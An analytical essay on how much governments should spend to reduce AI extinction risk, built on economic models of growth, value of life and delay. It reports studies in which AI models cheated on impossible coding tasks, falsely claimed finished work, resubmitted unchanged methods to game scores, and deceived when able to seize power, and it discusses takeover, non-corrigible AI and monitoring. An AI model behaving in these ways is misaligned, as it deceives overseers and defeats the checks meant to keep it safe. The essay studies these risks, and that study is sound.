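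Suppose spending could remove at most 0.02 percentage points of the risk, and the return on each extra dollar halves with every $100 billion spent. The first dollar then brings $4.70 of benefit. The whole $300 billion removes 0.0175 points, worth $595 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test. But the return falls below a dollar once the government has spent about $224 billion, so the remaining $76 billion costs more than it brings, and the best budget is roughly $22 billion a year. Spending ten times the original budget would cost $3 trillion for benefits that can't exceed $680 billion. A supporter of the modest claim of underinvestment could accept every number in this example and still reject a budget of 1% of GDP.

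Gan also assumes diminishing returns. Half of a laboratory's normal safety learning comes without dedicated computing power, for example from watching models in use, and the rest grows with the square root of the share of computing power that safety research receives. A laboratory that raised that share from 5% to 100% would learn only 2.7 times as fast. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same model to estimate what would happen if laboratories moved computing power from paying customers to safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These large reductions follow from the model's assumption about how productive safety research is, so they aren't evidence for that assumption.

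### What money has bought so far

The best recent evidence on what spending achieves concerns alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study Anthropic published in August, covers ten ways in which AI models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful).

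For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the copies shared their findings before trying again. They were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers or on test questions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

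The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. They beat the untrained models on a test that the AI researchers had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods helped with almost every failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with proposals from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven failures that the human proposals covered, the AI team found a better method than the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. But the AI team could test and revise about 150 methods, while the humans submitted an idea without seeing a score. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that picking the best of 150 noisy results overstates how well the winner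 works. On deception, the AI team closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but Anthropic puts the AI team's advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

An AI researcher costs about $4 an hour, excluding the cost of the training chips, while the humans earned $150 an hour. Five AI researchers could therefore produce about 150 tested ideas in 48 hours for about $960, whereas one human cost $1,200 for the eight hours it took to produce one untested idea.

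In a further experiment, closer to commercial practice, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the failures Sonnet was trying to fix.

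Success on a small model doesn't always carry over to a commercial one. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude worked on getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker teacher. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the measured gap in a week. The copies of Claude closed 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company suggests that its scoring was too simple and notes that it tried only one idea.

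Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built another automated system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. Anthropic was involved in all three studies, so independent teams still need to repeat them.

None of this shows how much it costs to reduce extinction risk, and economists' assumptions imply very different prices. At the break-even point, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points costs $340 billion. Jones's baseline implies about $830 billion. Shulman and Thornley's package implies between $8 billion and $40 billion for the same cut in the chance of a global catastrophe, though nearly all of that money would go to biological defences. Better estimates may be slow to come. In the online discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel argues that the field changes so fast that any estimate soon loses its value.

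### From test scores to extinction risk

To get from a better test score to a lower extinction risk, one has to multiply several numbers:

fall in extinction risk = total risk × share caused by this kind of failure × share of the failure fixed × share of the fix that lasts

Suppose the total risk is 1%, the failures on the public tests account for a hundredth of it, a programme fixes 85% of them, and half of the improvement survives in the powerful systems that companies later build. The risk then falls by about 0.004 percentage points, less than half the reduction needed to justify the $300 billion cost of the programme. If those failures account for a tenth of the risk, it falls by about 0.04 points and the programme is an excellent investment. The studies provide good evidence for the 85% figure but hardly any about how much of the total risk these failures account for.

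The share may be small. Chen and colleagues concede that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test. They also did not check whether the improvements last when a company later trains the model heavily for other tasks. A model that deceives people only when it has a real chance of seizing power would pass an ordinary honesty test.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a more general argument. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by putting it in a position to do enormous harm, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. People often get such judgments wrong, and an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice. In most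 sciences later experiments expose an error, but here it might come to light only when a company releases a dangerous system that it believes to be safe.

Combining many favourable results is also hard, because the tests may share a blind spot. A dangerous model with a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five. If all five tests have the same blind spot, the chance could be close to 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI-generated research than for human research, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

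Chen and colleagues' argument shows only that safety research could fail while producing encouraging results, not that it does. Some evidence suggests the worry is realistic. They cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. In their own study, they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the AI had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. After an investigation of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour that serious. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but it is still unclear how many other problems the checks miss.

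### Too few people

There might not be enough good work to spend $30 billion a year on. At $150 an hour, a full-time researcher costs about $300,000 a year, so the money could employ 100,000 researchers. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, reports that applications are growing by 80% a year but the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would take about ten years to become ten times larger. If funding grows faster than the number of researchers, much of it will go towards raising the salaries of people already in the field.

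Part of the budget could go to computing power and security, which need fewer safety researchers. AI systems that cost $4 an hour could do some of the research, but somebody would still have to decide whether the results mean anything. Anthropic expects that checking experiments, rather than thinking of them, could become the main bottleneck, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flood of AI-generated research would make the checking harder. The shortage of people is a good reason to expand a programme gradually, but it is weaker evidence about the right budget ten years from now.

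### When safety work makes AI stronger or faster

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer in one sense, but it is also a better product and more useful for building the next model. People can also mistake improved performance for improved safety, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns. Suppose a programme directly removes 0.02 percentage points of risk but adds 0.012 points by bringing dangerous systems sooner. Risk then falls by only 0.008 points, and the programme no longer breaks even on safety alone. In his second paper, Gan finds that a regulator who must decide in advance how to divide computing power loses little by not knowing how safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. Spending on security or independent testing probably carries less risk of speeding up dangerous systems than spending on making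 models more obedient.

Companies may also respond to safer systems by using them more freely, an effect called risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that seatbelt laws went along with more aggressive driving, which reduced the protection the belts gave. Other researchers found rougher play in youth ice hockey after helmets became compulsory.

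If risk is proportional to how much people use AI, and a safety measure cuts the danger of each use by a share a while use grows by a share b, then:

new risk = old risk × (1 − a)(1 + b)

If a measure cuts the risk of each use by a fraction a, the gain disappears when use grows by b = a/(1 − a). A measure that makes each use 20% safer achieves nothing if use grows by 25%, but if use grows by only 10%, the risk still falls by 12%. Smaller improvements take less growth to cancel. The $300 billion programme has to remove 0.9% of a 1% risk, and growth of about 0.9% in use would cancel that reduction. The formula suits accidents and misuse better than a single takeover by a superintelligence, where the important response would be a company's willingness to build a more powerful system at all.

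*AI Safety* (2024) describes that response. AI that seems safe attracts investment, the investment speeds up progress, and a dangerous system arrives sooner. As systems become more powerful, a small lapse could also do more damage. Safety spending could backfire in this way, but the size of the effect is unknown. Safety research can also have the opposite effect, since a test that reveals a danger gives a company a reason to hold back.

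Regulation can determine how much compensation occurs. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on the risk that each company may create per month, for example 1%. Under such a cap, better safety methods would allow a company that had slowed down to speed up again until it reached the limit. Gan explains that this kind of rule fixes the risk and lets the delay vary, while a rule on how laboratories divide their computing power fixes the timetable and lets the risk vary. The same research would therefore bring AI sooner under the cap but lower the monthly risk under the second rule. Safety spending under the cap would not necessarily be wasted, since earlier AI has benefits too, but it would not buy the reduction in risk it was meant to.

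### The wrong problem

Some critics think even effective spending would go to the wrong problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that AI safety should focus on current harms, which fall mostly on already marginalised people. This is partly a claim about whose suffering deserves attention first, so a calculation about extinction can't refute it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a version that concerns extinction directly. In this version, AI could destroy humanity only through some human weakness, so reducing those weaknesses would reduce the danger. Since societies have other good reasons to reduce them, the argument goes, they have little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. This last step is doubtful, because something can be necessary for a disaster and still be slow or expensive to change. Every house fire needs oxygen, for example,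 but removing the air from houses is not a practical way to prevent fires. People will probably remain careless and greedy for longer than it takes to build very powerful AI.

The objection has some force, because not knowing which danger matters does make spending less effective on average. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in ten chance that its programme addresses the danger that matters. To break even on average, the programme has to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points in the case where it does address that danger. This is less of a problem for measures that help against several dangers, such as securing the most powerful models against theft, than for research on one theory of how AI might go wrong.

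### Paying to find out

Uncertainty about whether mitigation works is also a reason to spend money on finding out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the $300 billion programme would lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points, a benefit worth $1,700 billion, and a 90% chance that it would do nothing. The average benefit is $170 billion, so the government shouldn't fund the programme. But if a study could show in advance whether the programme works, the government would have a 10% chance of a net gain of $1,400 billion, so it should be willing to pay up to $140 billion for the study.

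Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one gives a favourable result 60% of the time when a programme works and 10% of the time when it is useless, it is still worth $57 billion. If the second figure is above 31%, the study is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would not justify the spending. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of error. If the usual sort of research would look equally encouraging whether or not the methods worked, more of it won't help a government decide.

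The most useful studies are therefore those that could prove safety researchers wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest using knowledge of one generation of models to predict the failures of the next. Funders could ask for these predictions, and for predictions of which fixes will last, before a company trains a model, and then publish the results. Researchers in AI control already test monitoring systems against AI playing a saboteur. These experiments can't measure extinction risk, but they can show whether safety methods tend to keep working as models become more capable. If the methods repeatedly failed, the case for a large programme would be much weaker.

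Suppose the study delays the programme by two years, which reduces its potential benefit by a fifth, to $1,360 billion. If the programme has a 10% chance of success, a perfect study is still worth $106 billion, because the government would not have funded the programme without it. If the chance is 50%, the government expects to gain $550 billion by starting immediately and $530 billion by waiting, so it should start immediately. Sceptics of safety research therefore have reason to pay for better evidence before funding it, but people who already think it probably works have reason to begin now.

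A government could fund the programme in stages, starting with the projects that seem most promising, learning what works, and expanding if the methods hold up on later models. Knowledge gained early would also protect every system built afterwards, which is why early spending on safety does better in Gan's calculations. Funding in stages works only if dangerous AI arrives slowly enough for the government to see the results in time to act on them.

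## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

A government that holds AI back while it waits for better evidence also delays AI's benefits. Jones's model of how much to spend omits this loss because it assumes that mitigation has no effect on growth, though he had examined the loss in earlier work. In a talk summarised by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), he called AI fundamentally different from nuclear technology because it combines a chance of extinction with enormous possible benefits.

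A cost-benefit analysis of banning an AI system has to count the growth the ban would prevent. Suppose the system would raise consumption by 1%, or $560 a year for the average American. If a life is worth $10 million, a person would pay $560 to avoid a 1 in 18,000 risk of death. If the system's yearly chance of killing everyone is smaller than that, the consumption lost to a ban is worth more than the reduction in risk.

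The better the life people can expect after AI arrives, the more they lose if it kills them first, so optimism about AI is a reason to pay for making it safe as well as a reason to build it. Jones (2023) points out in the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* that the benefits and risks are hard to separate, because the futures in which AI makes people richest are probably also the most dangerous.

### Whether utility has a ceiling

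In the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when people should accept a chance of extinction in return for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how much they gain from becoming very rich.

Jones measures consumption, c, as a multiple of today's American average, and gives death a utility of zero. The utility of a year of life is 6 + ln c if θ is 1, and 7 − 1/c if θ is 2. Both formulas give 6 at today's consumption, because he values a year of life at about six years of consumption. He gets that figure by spreading a $10 million value of life over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, and dividing by annual consumption of around $40,000. In his later paper on spending, he uses $56,000 for consumption, which gives about 4.5 years instead of six.

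| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility of a year, θ = 1 | Utility of a year, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

If θ is 1, every tenfold rise in consumption adds another 2.3 to utility, so utility has no ceiling. If θ is 2, utility can't pass 7, so even unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to today's level of 6. Suppose people could become a hundred times richer overnight, at some risk of dying at once, and would otherwise stay as rich as they are now. If θ is 1, they should accept a risk of up to 43%, since a 57% chance of a utility of 10.6 is worth about as much as 6 for certain. If θ is 2, they should accept only 14%. If they were offered unlimited wealth instead, they should accept any risk short of certain death when θ is 1, but still only about 14% when θ is 2.

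An online discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because people who care little about enormously good futures won't accept much risk to reach them. That describes the mathematics fairly, but there are reasons to assume a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner note that most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. Jones finds it unappealing that, with θ at 1 or less, people would take any gamble short of sure annihilation to become infinitely rich.

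Economists estimate θ from choices people make at ordinary incomes. Nobody has observed people choosing between being ten and a thousand times richer than Americans are today, so every result about explosive growth extrapolates far beyond the data. These models also use θ to describe both how people spread their consumption over time and how willing they are to gamble with everyone's survival, and Growiec and Prettner concede that it isn't obvious how the two are related.

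### Running a dangerous AI for a while

Jones's first model concerns an AI that people can switch on and later switch off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a yearly chance δ that everyone dies. People choose the number of years, T, that makes this expression as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the probability of surviving T years, and the second is the utility of people's consumption at that point. To keep the algebra simple, the model has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, with consumption constant afterwards.

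Running the AI for one more year brings g more consumption but adds a probability δ of losing everything. Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should keep the AI running as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g, and should stop when:

v(c) = g/δ

Suppose growth is 10% a year and extinction risk is 1% a year, so g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life, v, starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them. If θ is 1, v is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. If θ is 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

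| θ | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the danger is 2% a year, g/δ is only 5. Since v starts at 6, which is higher, people should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values θ takes. With θ at 1, doubling the yearly danger changes the best policy from forty years of AI to none. Jones says he made up both figures for the danger.

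The model also leaves out growth from sources other than AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a blog post, adds economic growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. With θ close to 1, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 and lowers the total risk worth taking from about 31% to 14%.

People with different incomes should disagree about such an AI. If θ is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone consuming half the American average, and 13 years to someone consuming twice the average. The poorer person should therefore accept even the AI with a 2% yearly risk, while the richer one should reject even the AI with a 1% risk. Neither may get to choose, because Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to be made for everyone by a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers, they think, suggest an exceptional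 tolerance for existential risk.

### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, people make a single choice, either to adopt the AI permanently or never to adopt it. Adopting it carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies immediately. If they don't adopt it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones discounts the future by another 1% a year, which together with the death rate makes a total discount rate of 2%.

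With θ at 2, the value of the future is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g), which is 325 with 2% growth and 341.7 with 10% growth. Adopting the AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. The table lists this threshold for other cases, including a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| θ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
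|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

In Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones says that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly true if θ is 2 or 3. If θ is close to 1, however, the tolerated extinction risk is 35% for 10% growth and 93% for a singularity.

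These thresholds apply to a single gamble. If five new systems in a row each carried a 4.9% risk, the combined risk would be 22%, and the later systems would justify less risk than the first because growth would already be high. The model also treats society as a single person who can decline the gamble. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, another blog post, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if".

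### Why longer lives count for more

When θ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the tolerated risk far more than infinite wealth does. If 0.5% of people die each year instead of 1%, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. The total discount in the formula falls from 2% to 1.5%, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy each future year. With θ at 2 and 10% growth, the future is then worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the tolerated risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

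The utility a person can get from consumption each year has a ceiling, so somebody whose utility is already 6.9 a year gains almost nothing from more money but gains another 6.9 from living another year. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both affect life expectancy.

The argument can be even stronger for people alive today who care only about themselves. An American with 40 years left faces an average death rate of about 2.5% a year. If AI halved that rate, the same formula would justify an extinction risk of about 40%.

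The tolerated risk depends on how medicine would progress without the dangerous AI. In the model, the death rate stays at 1% forever if people reject that AI. If ordinary research would lower the rate to 0.75% anyway, the tolerated risk falls from 29% to about 19%. If researchers could achieve the whole improvement with safe, narrow medical AI, the tolerated risk falls to about 4%. People should therefore accept a large risk for cures only if they can't get most of them more safely.

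Longer lives also reverse the effect of caring more about the distant future. In the singularity case with θ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the tolerated risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves mortality, discounting less raises it from 30% to 91%. Part of the reason is that Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year, so doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time without making the population grow forever. A planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that doubling.

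He also admits that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. If the chance of extinction is worse, all these thresholds are too high.

### The danger from a takeover

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question about transformative AI, but they allow for dangers that appear years later. Their scenarios branch four times. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁, takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂, and has harmful goals from the start with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it is "non-corrigible", meaning that it won't correct them when they turn out to be mistaken. The chance of catastrophe is:

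p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%. They offer such values only as rough guesses because they know of no survey that has asked experts about each step separately.

Growiec and Prettner assume that the economy grows by 1.75% a year if people stay in charge and, in their baseline, by 30% if AI takes over. They argue that an economy can't grow that fast while it depends on slow human decisions. Under this assumption, people can get the faster growth only by accepting a takeover. If they could have much faster growth and still keep control, they would have less reason to accept one.

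The baseline also sets θ at 1.5 and the discount rate at 3%. A planner acting for humanity then compares a future without a takeover with four dangerous ones.

| Danger after a takeover | When the planner accepts it |
|---|---|
| A single chance of immediate extinction | If the chance is below 0.28% |
| A 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, then a chance of extinction after 50 years | If the later chance is below 1.2% |
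| Certain extinction at a known date | If the date is at least 196 years away |
| A yearly danger that keeps rising with consumption | Never |

One sentence in the paper misprints the first figure as 0.0028%, but the table and the closing discussion both give 0.28%. The "never" is too strong, because a small enough danger must always be worth accepting. By a rough calculation from the paper's formulas, the planner should accept a danger that starts at about 1 in 23,000 a year and rises slowly.

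A more patient planner is even more cautious here. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% lowers the tolerated immediate risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Such a planner cares mostly about the distant future, when ordinary growth would have brought people close to the ceiling anyway. Without a ceiling the result reverses, and with θ at 0.7 the baseline planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

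Growiec and Prettner conclude that, with a realistic θ, the planner would probably avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was "almost" completely safe.

### What their tables say a year of life is worth

That conclusion depends on the value of starting consumption, C₀, which Growiec and Prettner do not report. They measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, at which utility is zero and life has no value, and say only that C₀ is today's level. But their tables contain enough information to calculate C₀.

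With θ at 1.5, the utility of a year is 2(1 − 1/√C). Adding up all future years at a 3% discount rate gives these totals:

- without a takeover, 2 × (33.33 − 25.81/√C₀)
- after a safe takeover, 2 × (33.33 − 5.56/√C₀)

Here 33.33 is 1/0.03. The other two numbers are 1/(0.03 + 0.0175/2) and 1/(0.03 + 0.30/2), which bring in the two growth rates. The planner is indifferent when the chance of surviving the takeover, multiplied by the second total, equals the first. The tolerated risk is therefore:

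(20.25/√C₀) ÷ (33.33 − 5.56/√C₀)

This equals 0.28% when √C₀ is about 217, or C₀ is about 47,000. The same value reproduces the published thresholds for θ = 1 and θ = 2, so it is almost certainly the value used in the tables. It looks like annual consumption per person in dollars, which would put the subsistence level at one dollar a year.

With θ at 1.5, a year of life is worth 2(√C₀ − 1) years of consumption, or about 430. At $56,000 a year, that is $24 million for a year of life and nearly $1 billion for the 40 years an average American has left. In his paper on spending, Jones values a year of life at 4.5 years of consumption, or $10 million for the 40 years.

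To match his figure, √C₀ has to be 1 + 4.5/2 = 3.25, so C₀ is about 10.6. The tolerated risk is then 6.23 ÷ 31.62, or 19.7%. With the six years of consumption he used in the earlier paper, the risk falls to 15.8%.

| θ | Value of a year of life in the published tables, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk, as published | Tolerated risk if a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
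| 1 | 11 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 10% |

The last column is a recalculation from the published formulas, not a result from the paper or from a published criticism. Growiec and Prettner released their replication files in May 2026, so other economists can check the starting value directly.

The other baseline thresholds change just as much. The planner would accept certain extinction after 56 years instead of 196, and an 84% chance of extinction after 50 years instead of 1.2%. The 84% is so high partly because the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, which gives a year of life 50 years from now less than a quarter of the weight of a year today.

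With θ set to 2 and Jones's growth rates, discounting and value of life, Growiec and Prettner's equation gives exactly the same 4.9% as his. Their far more cautious results come mainly from how much they value life, not from a different account of the danger.

One could defend the higher value by arguing that humanity's survival is worth far more than the value people place on avoiding small risks to themselves would suggest. Growiec and Prettner mention that evolution may have made humans especially averse to dangers that threaten everybody at once, since people who die one at a time can leave descendants. But this argument would justify a single fixed premium, whereas the value in the tables changes with θ. A year of life is worth about a hundred times Jones's figure when θ is 1.5 and about ten thousand times when θ is 2, even though nothing about extinction differs between the two cases.

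The lower value has a fault too. Setting C₀ at 10.6 implies that life isn't worth living below about a tenth of American consumption, or $5,300 a year. Much of humanity lives on less and plainly wants to go on living. With θ at 2, the threshold in Jones's own formula is a seventh of average consumption. When θ is well above 1, a single curve of this kind can't match both what Americans pay for safety and the fact that very poor people value their lives. The 20% is therefore useful for testing how fragile the 0.28% is, but it isn't a better estimate.

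A planner who tolerates a 0.28% risk of extinction would reject transformative AI on almost any expert's estimate of the danger. A planner who tolerates 20% would accept it on the median estimates of 5% and 10% from the surveys of AI researchers, provided that a takeover brought growth of 30% a year. If it brought only 5%, the tolerated risk would fall to about 8%. If people could instead have 5% growth without a takeover, the tolerated risk would be about 12%.

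A planner willing to accept some extinction risk for AI's benefits should still pay to reduce that risk whenever the reduction is worth more than it costs. This holds even if the actual risk is 15% and the planner would tolerate up to 20%. At 20%, the danger would cancel out all of AI's benefits, and the planner would expect to gain nothing from it.

### The price of removing the risk

Growiec and Prettner base their charge of "colossal" underinvestment on the share of consumption that people would give up every year for complete safety. They report this price only for θ at 1, because with a higher θ the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything. For a chance p of immediate extinction, the price is:

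1 − e^(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

Here g is the growth rate after the takeover and ρ is the discount rate. In the baseline, ln C₀ is 10.76 and g/ρ is 0.30/0.03, or 10. Removing a 10% risk is therefore worth 1 − e^(−2.08), or 87.5% of consumption. Nearly half of the exponent comes from growth, because people will pay more to survive when the future they would lose is richer.

The value of life affects willingness to pay much less than it affects the tolerated risk. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, willingness to pay falls only from 87.5% to about 77%. With the same value of life and θ at 1.5, it is about 88%. Willingness to pay therefore remains large after the recalculation, although the advice against building transformative AI no longer holds.

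In the model, people start paying the 87.5% when AI takes over, from an economy that grows by 30% a year, so the figure does not mean that people today should live on an eighth of their income. After about seven years of payments, they would consume as much as they did before, and from then on they would be richer than they are now despite the payments.

The 87.5% figure also measures willingness to pay rather than optimal spending, because the model includes no way for spending to reduce the risk. Suppose that spending 5% of consumption every year would lower the risk from 10% to 6%, and that further spending would achieve nothing. The planner should then spend 5%, even though complete safety would still be worth 87.5% of consumption.

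According to the formula, giving up 1% of consumption every year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points, or 0.07 points if a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. For the United States, 1% of consumption is about $190 billion a year. At the higher threshold, someone who puts the risk at 10% would have to believe that this money could remove about 1/150 of it. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from research on safety methods, not from this calculation.

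Growiec and Prettner add that even Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the danger implies a price of at least 10% of consumption. This confuses the overall chance of extinction with the chance of extinction if a takeover happens. In the numbers they use to illustrate his view, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 0.01%, mainly because a takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening. But they calculate the price as if the takeover were certain, which raises the chance of extinction to about 2%. With the baseline growth and discount rates, that price is 25% of consumption. Allowing for the small chance of a takeover reduces it to about 0.14%, or $27 billion a year for the United States. That is still more than five hundred times what the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 ($50 million, according to a source they cite), but it is also a price for eliminating the risk completely.

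Growiec and Prettner called global safety efforts "vastly insufficient" in the abstract of their April 2025 version, but only "insufficient" in the April 2026 abstract, although the word "colossal" remains in the text. Their numbers do support the claim that the United States should spend $190 billion a year if the risk is near 10% and the spending would remove a hundredth of it.

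## Whether to delay AI or hurry through the danger

A society can make AI safer by delaying it as well as by spending money. If the society holds back a dangerous AI system for a year, researchers have longer to make the system safe, but some people will die of illnesses the system might have cured.

### What a year of delay costs

As Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a one-year delay that lowers extinction risk by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. Even if AI would have prevented every death from any cause, the delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, so it would still save more lives than it lost.

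A smaller reduction in risk can easily make the delay a bad bargain.

| Share of yearly deaths that AI would prevent | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.76 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points |
| 10% | 0.08 points |

These figures hold even if doctors need a decade to put AI's discoveries to use, because a one-year delay still moves every later cure back by a year. If AI only cures diseases, delay looks better when we count years of life instead of deaths. Most people who die are old and might gain ten years from a cure, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If AI could also reverse ageing, the old would have as much to lose as the young, and counting deaths would be about right.

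The example leaves out economic growth. In Jones's model of a single gamble, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, so a year's delay leaves people about 8% poorer at every later date. With θ at 2, that loss is worth about 0.7 years of today's consumption, while avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 3.4 years. With θ at 1, the figures are 4 and 5.5 years. The delay is still worthwhile in both cases, but only narrowly when θ is 1.

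It also leaves out illnesses that don't kill, people not yet born, and other catastrophes that AI might help prevent. The one-point fall in risk is the least certain number, because it depends on what researchers do with the extra year.

### How long people alive today should wait

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with extinction risk x increases life expectancy when:

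(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

People should then accept any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit falls to 33%.

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Let p be the initial risk, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the death rate afterwards. The best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

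If the expression in square brackets is below 1, people should launch immediately. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Each yearly fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. The best wait is short when research works very well, because it soon removes most of the risk, and also when it hardly works, because waiting achieves little. If people discount the future at 3% a year, distant centuries of life count for less. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, this discounting changes the best policy from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be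 twice as good, launching now is best again.

Bostrom's formula greatly overstates the harm of a short delay. He sets the death rate at 1 in 40 a year so that people live another 40 years on average. At that rate, 205 million people worldwide would die in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, some delay is worthwhile under the published formula only when the initial risk is above about 19%. With the actual death rate, the threshold is about 6%. This is a check on the formula, not a published criticism. The overstatement is smaller for long delays, because today's population would age in the meantime and die at a higher rate.

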